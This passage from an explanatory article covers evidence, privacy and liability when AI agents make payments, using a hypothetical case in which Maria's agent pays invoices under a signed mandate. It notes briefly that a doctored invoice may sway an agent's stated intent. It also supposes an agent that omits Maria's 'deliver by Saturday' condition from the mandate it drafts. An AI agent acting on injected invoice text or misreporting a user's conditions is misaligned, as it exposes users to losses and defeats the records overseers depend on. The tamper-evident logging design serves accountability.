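Suppose r₂ records a payment to the thief's account, 66-9020, and someone changes it to the supplier's account, 20-4471. The altered record produces a different h₂, which changes h₃. Anyone who kept the original h₃ can detect the change.

However, an administrator who controls the whole log can alter r₂ and recompute every later hash. The administrator can also delete the newest records, since the shorter chain is still consistent. The organisation therefore has to give the latest hash regularly to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor. If it does this every hour, the auditor can detect any change to records older than an hour, but cannot use the hash chain to detect events that nobody recorded.

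The finance system and the bank should each log the requests they receive, using accounts that the agent cannot access. Otherwise, the people affected depend on the agent's operator to discover what happened. The Australian government was in this position when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access weeks later. AP2's signed receipts help because the merchant and its payment processor each produce a record that the agent cannot forge.

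The log should record an agent's account of its intent, but only as a claim, because a doctored invoice may have influenced it. A hash chain can preserve the statement and a signature can prove which agent made it, but the statement may still be false. A draft AP2 mandate is also only a claim, because the agent writes it. It becomes evidence of Maria's decision only when she approves it on a surface the agent does not control.

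### Tracing the $4,200 payment to Maria

AP2 does not directly fit Maria's invoices, because it is designed for checkouts that a merchant signs, and its documentation lists bank transfer support as planned. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is closer, because it lets a business give its agents credentials, specify what they may buy and limit their spending. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore in which an agent used the Mastercard system to buy digital services.

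Maria's organisation could still borrow the idea of a signed mandate. On Friday morning, before the agent opens any invoice, the finance system lists the forty approved invoices, which total $96,500. Maria signs the list on her phone, along with three conditions: pay each invoice once, pay no more than the listed amount, and pay only to the account on file. This needs only one approval, like one of NIST's "flight plans".

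To trace the $4,200 payment for invoice 731 back to her, the organisation would need these records:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the invoice, with its amount and the document's hash | Finance system | Which colleague accepted the bill, and which version they saw |
| Signed list and conditions, as Maria's phone displayed them | Finance system, with a copy for Maria | Maria approved this text |
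| Token with its actor field | Login system | Which agent could act for Maria at that time |
| Payment request, signed by the agent and containing the list's hash | Finance system | This agent requested the payment under Maria's mandate |
| Decision, with the rule and the values compared | Policy engine | The payment fell within the mandate |
| Documents and tool results sent to the agent | Gateway outside the agent | What could have influenced the request |
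| Confirmation of the transfer | Bank | Where the money went and when |

In *Who Said 'Buy'?*, the payments lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar ask who could show what a company approved if someone altered its agent's instructions before a payment. Here, the finance system could show what Maria approved, because an altered list would no longer match her signature. The system would not detect a change made before she signed.

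The mandate also allows for some unexpected changes, because the amount it lists is a maximum. If a credit note reduces the debt by $300, the agent can pay $3,900. If a late fee raises the bill to $4,250, Maria has to sign again.

If supplier 118 turned out to be a fraud, the payment would still have been within the mandate, but the investigator could use the records to identify the colleague who approved the fake invoice.

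### Privacy costs

Detailed evidence of what people approved also shows what they want, what they can afford and when they were working. AP2 reduces this exposure through selective disclosure. The trusted surface can replace each name on the list of permitted sellers with a hash, and the agent reveals only the names a recipient needs. Northside Shoes could confirm that it is on Maria's list without learning that Harbour Sports is too. The trusted surface may also add meaningless hashes to hide how many sellers she considered.

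Hashing does not hide a value that someone can guess. Anyone could hash the names of a few hundred shoe shops and look for a match, so AP2 requires the software to add random data to each value before hashing it.

The price cap is harder to hide. AP2 puts it in the payment mandate, which the merchant does not normally receive. But AP2 also lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and the processor checks that mandate. If Northside Shoes did this, it could learn that Maria would have paid $200. The agent reveals the cap only after the shop has signed its price, so the shop could not raise the price of this purchase, but it could keep the figure for her next one.

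Keeping evidence for disputes also conflicts with deleting personal data, because an investigator needs the original text to verify a hash years later. Maria's organisation could put only hashes with added random data in the chain and store the documents separately. It could then delete an old document without breaking the chain, but could no longer prove what the document contained. Shared services like those EMVCo proposes raise a larger concern because they could bring together records of many people's intentions.

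### Who bears the loss

AP2 gives card networks evidence for deciding who is responsible, but it does not allocate losses. Existing law deals best with purchases that nobody authorised. Biometric Update reports that Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. In the United States, Regulation Z generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Under the regulation, use is unauthorised if the person lacks actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit from it.

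Maria would probably not qualify for that protection over the late trainers, because she authorised the agent to buy them and she received them. The seller also kept its promise, since its offer specified standard shipping. Lawyers can draw on established rules about delegation, but courts developed those rules for human representatives such as estate agents. If courts treat AI agents similarly, purchases within the authority a person grants would generally bind that person.

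In practice, Maria might depend on a retailer's returns policy or her card issuer's goodwill. PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. American Express has promised future protection for eligible customers against charges caused by agent error, but only if a registered agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. Under its current outline, customers may be unable to claim if those instructions are subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" item.

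"Deliver by Saturday" is specific enough to verify. If Maria had approved that condition and the agent had ignored it, she would have a good claim under such a scheme. But the agent left it out of the mandate, so Amex would have no approved condition to compare with the purchase.

Under the EU's payment services directive, strong customer authentication shifts liability for fraud to the card issuer, as Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks*. The remaining disputes often involve a genuine customer who authenticated the payment and later contests it. The issuer must then judge the customer's intent from evidence such as past purchases and delivery records. A mandate would add the customer's written limits to that evidence, but it would not settle a disagreement about something the customer never wrote down.

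Businesses have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for most business bank transfers, generally treats a payment order as the customer's own if the bank verified it in good faith using a commercially reasonable procedure that the bank and customer had agreed on. If the invoice agent signs the $4,200 transfer correctly, Maria's organisation will probably bear the loss, even if the supplier was a fraud. Depending on its contract with the agent's vendor, it might recover something from them. Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies to check now how such contracts divide responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions, and whether they guarantee access to the logs needed to prove that it did.
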